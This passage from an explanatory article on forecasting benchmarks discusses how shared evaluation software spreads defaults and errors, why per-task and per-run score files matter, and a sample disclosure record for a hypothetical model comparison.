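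When benchmark tables share software, they also share any problems caused by its default settings. A limit of 512 steps puts models that need more at a disadvantage in every table that uses it. CycleNet's error on Traffic, for example, was still falling between 336 and 720 steps. Defaults can also have unintended effects. TFB's experiments start with a batch size of 32 and halve it, to as little as 8, when a model runs out of memory, so large models may train under different conditions from small ones.

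Mistakes spread the same way, as the dropped last batch did through the Informer code. Baczek and colleagues' paper on the NVIDIA tool includes a formula for testing whether two models differ over *K* training runs. The printed formula divides the spread between runs by *K* instead of by the square root of *K*. With four runs per model, this doubles the test statistic, so chance differences are more likely to look significant. If the software follows the printed formula, every comparison made with it has the same fault.

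Shared software doesn't control for differences inside the models. Two networks can be tested in the same pipeline while only one has instance normalisation or separate parameters for each series. Moretti and colleagues make this point in reply to the view that better datasets and fair tuning would be enough. TFB users can also change the configuration, so "tested with TFB" doesn't identify the settings. A paper should publish its configuration file and the software version.

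### Why separate scores matter

A score file lists each model's error on every task, ideally for every run, before any averaging. Readers can use it to apply a different average, check that the bold type marks the best scores, leave out a doubtful dataset, or look at the tasks most like their own. Sikder and Pillutla recomputed the GIFT-Eval ranking on ten subsets, such as weekly data or short horizons, and found a different leader on three of them.

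Score files also expose clerical errors that would not be visible in a table of averages. GIFT-Eval had 130 registered entries in September 2026 but displayed only 128. Sikder and Pillutla traced the two missing entries to the website's code, which matches result files to model descriptions by name. They also found that two entries in TIME's history had identical scores on 96 of 98 tasks for three minutes, perhaps because someone uploaded the wrong file.

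GIFT-Eval, fev-bench, Chronos Benchmark II, TIME and BOOM all publish files with scores for each entry and task. Sikder and Pillutla found no such files for TFB and its online leaderboard, TSLib, ProbTS, the Monash archive or Chronos Benchmark I. TSFM-Bench, a benchmark for pretrained forecasters, publishes its code but no results files. TS-Arena ranks models by a rating whose update formula isn't public, so outsiders can't reproduce the ranking.

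Scores for each run matter as much as scores for each task. If a paper reports only an average over three seeds, readers can't tell whether one run failed or calculate the spread. A file of the separate scores for a typical paper would be small.

### A disclosure record for one table

Suppose a paper introduces a network called NewNet and compares it with four baselines on ETTh2, Weather and Electricity at the four usual horizons. The following record would fit on half a page. "With code" means a reader could verify the entry by reading or running the released code.

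| Item | Entry | Can a reader verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Seasonal naive, DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer. N-BEATS left out for lack of computing time | The list, yes; the reason, no |
| Datasets | Traffic left out because NewNet needed more than 24 GB of memory | With code |
| Tuning | 20 trials per network and dataset, chosen by validation MSE. Learning rate 0.0001–0.01; 1–4 layers and width 64–512 where these apply. About 150 earlier trials of NewNet during development | The ranges, with code; the number of trials, no |
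| Input length | 96, 336 or 720 steps, chosen in the same search; chosen lengths in the score file | With code |
| Scaling and inputs | Mean and standard deviation from the training part; RevIN in every network; no calendar features | With code |
| Training loss | Squared error for every network | With code |
| Test windows | Last batch kept; 2,545 windows on ETTh2 at a horizon of 336 | Yes, from the score file |
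| Seeds | 1, 2 and 3; the table gives averages | The averages, yes; whether there were other seeds, no |
| Bold type | Lowest average before rounding; all tied models in bold | Yes, from the score file |
| Copied results | iTransformer on Electricity, all four horizons, from a named table in an earlier paper; 96-step input, one seed | The numbers, yes; the conditions, only if the earlier paper states them |

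The score file for this table would have 148 rows, including the four copied results. Each row would give the dataset, horizon, model, seed, both errors and the number of test windows.

The record doesn't correct the unequal comparisons in the table. On Electricity, iTransformer uses 96 past steps and wasn't tuned by NewNet's developers, while NewNet could use up to 720 steps. A lead for NewNet there would be little evidence that its design is better. With the record, readers can see this and disregard those four comparisons, which they couldn't do if the table gave the numbers without a source.

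The entries that nobody can verify mostly concern work done before the final runs, such as earlier trials and discarded seeds. Logging software would help, though it can't record trials run outside it. Submitting forecasts before the outcomes exist would rule out tuning on the test data, but it wouldn't show how much tuning each model had received.

### Cost, box-ticking and narrow benchmarks

Reporting what happened in existing experiments takes very little work, but some of the proposals also require new experiments, such as tests at several input lengths. Moretti and colleagues left 5 of 80 results blank in one of their own tables because the runs exceeded their computing budget. If reviewers required complete reruns of every baseline, small research groups would struggle to publish. A reasonable compromise is to require this reporting from everyone, and new runs only where the paper's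 main claim depends on them.

Authors can also fill in a form without giving useful information. They may write "we used the full test set" from habit, whereas a specific count such as "2,545 windows" can be checked. Even an accurate answer may not make a result reproducible. The developers of most top GIFT-Eval entries declared that their models had no reproduction code, which is honest but leaves outsiders unable to rebuild the models.

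A standard could also entrench the usual datasets. Researchers who already have the expected window counts and input lengths for ETTh2 have less reason to try rainfall or retail sales. EPIFORGE reduces this risk by requiring researchers to justify their forecast horizon instead of prescribing one. TFB's developers accept a new dataset if it widens the range of characteristics in their collection, so a shared standard doesn't require a fixed list of datasets.

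### Accurate tables and the wrong goal

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto argue that researchers treat small reductions in MSE and MAE as the purpose of forecasting, while users often need something else. For example, investors who use moving averages to follow trends judge the averages by returns and risk, not by how closely they match each day's price. Even with more careful reporting of MSE, those investors wouldn't know which method to use.

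They propose judging forecasts by their errors, by how well they preserve structure such as trends and seasonal patterns, and by their value for decisions. They also want papers to show how errors vary between test windows. Their example plots DLinear's forecasts of transformer oil temperature in its worst window, its best window and one close to the average.

The case for measuring value to users is strong, but structure is harder to judge. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a random walk, a series in which each change is independent of the past. From a single starting date, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a flat line at the last observed value, which has none of the ups and downs of the real series. A measure that rewarded realistic structure could rank a worse forecast higher. The measures of trend strength that Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto suggest also need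 care, because a steady rise and a steady fall can score the same.

Additional measures would also give authors more results to choose from when they decide what to highlight, so the rules for reporting would matter more. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto want to keep average errors but put them in context. Much of that context could come from the same score files if they listed the error in each test window. A grid operator could then look up the windows with the highest demand, unless the test code had discarded them.
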